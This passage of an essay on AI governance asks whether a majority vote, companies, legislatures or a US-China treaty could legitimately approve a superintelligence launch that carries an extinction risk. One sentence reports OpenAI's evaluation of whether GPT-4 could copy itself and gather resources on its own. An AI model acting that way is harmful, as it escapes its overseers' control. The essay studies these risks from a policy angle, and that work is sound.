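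In "Is Democracy Special?" (1979), Brian Barry imagined five railway passengers who must decide whether to allow smoking in their compartment. Voting seems the natural method, but Barry noticed that this is partly because nobody's vital interests are at stake. A passenger whom smoke would make dangerously ill has good reason not to accept the result, and the others could not justify it to her by pointing out that she had a vote. Everyone who votes no in the launch vote is in the same position, because their vital interests are at stake too.

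Defenders of majority rule can reply that democracies already risk the lives of people who object. About 16 million Americans served in the Second World War, many of them conscripts, and roughly 2.5 per cent died. In 1905 the US Supreme Court let Massachusetts fine a man who refused a smallpox vaccination, although vaccines occasionally kill. Governments have also risked the lives of people who had no vote. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, and people in other countries, such as Brazil, had no say in how he handled it.

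These precedents show that a democracy may sometimes impose a risk of death, but the acceptable ones are less like launching a superintelligence than they seem. Conscription and vaccination protected people from an enemy or a disease that already threatened them. Many countries exempt conscientious objectors from combat, and the court in the vaccination case accepted that people might have to be excused if the vaccine would seriously harm them. A superintelligence might protect people from disease and ageing, which also threaten them already, so the comparison has some force. But nobody who objected to the launch could be exempted from the consequences if it failed, and a 10 per cent risk is about four times the death rate among Americans who served in the war. Kennedy's gamble is the nearest precedent, and hardly anyone would cite it as a model for how a government should treat people in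 other countries, such as Brazilians.

The law may also limit what a majority can approve. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a serious threat. If they are right, a government could not escape this duty by holding a referendum. But the principle's exact content is disputed, and a duty to regulate a risk does not necessarily mean a duty to eliminate it.

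A majority vote seems enough for risks no larger than those people already impose on one another, at least if the benefits are widely shared. It doesn't seem enough for a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone, though it would still be much better than a decision by five engineers.

### Who decides now

AI companies now make most of these decisions themselves. Häggström notes that OpenAI, in its report on GPT-4, judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said that further research was needed to understand these risks. OpenAI released the model in 2023 anyway. Later that year, it published rules that rated its models' risk from low to critical in four areas and limited what the company could do with a model at each level. OpenAI wrote those rules for itself, without the consent of anyone else at risk.

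The public seems unhappy with this arrangement. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's respondents put international scientific organisations first and technology companies fourth when asked who should determine how to develop superhuman AI. Many people may therefore want a say in who decides, without wanting to decide the technical questions themselves.

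Legislatures have wider authority than companies but have used little of it to address the risk of human extinction. Druzin and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI as unacceptably risky but doesn't directly address extinction. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, though Noetel says the state now regulates the most advanced models. Elected representatives approved these laws, so voters in those places have indirectly agreed to them, but the laws do not authorise anyone to endanger people elsewhere.

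Employees of AI companies have tried to influence the decision from inside, for example by publishing the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Such a letter shows only that the people who signed it agree with it. They were not elected, though they may understand the danger better than most legislators.

In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of leading technology companies reached an accord at the White House. According to El Balad, its measures are voluntary and include independent evaluations of AI models and regular meetings on good practice, but no binding federal rules. An elected president took part, which gives the accord some democratic backing in the United States. But it doesn't require companies to meet independent safety standards, and 86 per cent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted such a requirement, even if it slowed development. People in other countries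 had no part in the accord.

The United States and China also agreed that month to hold talks on advanced AI. The two countries have a little over a fifth of the world's population, and only the United States holds competitive elections. Neither government has yet obtained even the other's agreement to launch superintelligence or halt its development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would go much further. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 per cent risk of extinction unacceptable. Their treaty would ban training any AI with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Projects using between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would need approval and monitoring. An executive council,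 at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty and could admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that few other countries matter as much to AI development, and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

Deciding quickly is useful when inspectors discover a new way to evade the limits, but worrying when the question is whether to lift them. Scher and colleagues describe a halt that lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely, which meets the Statement on Superintelligence's demand for safety but not its demand for public support. Two governments could have good grounds for stopping a launch on behalf of people they do not represent, because those people could still choose differently later. To permit a launch, the two governments would need the agreement of many more people than their own citizens.
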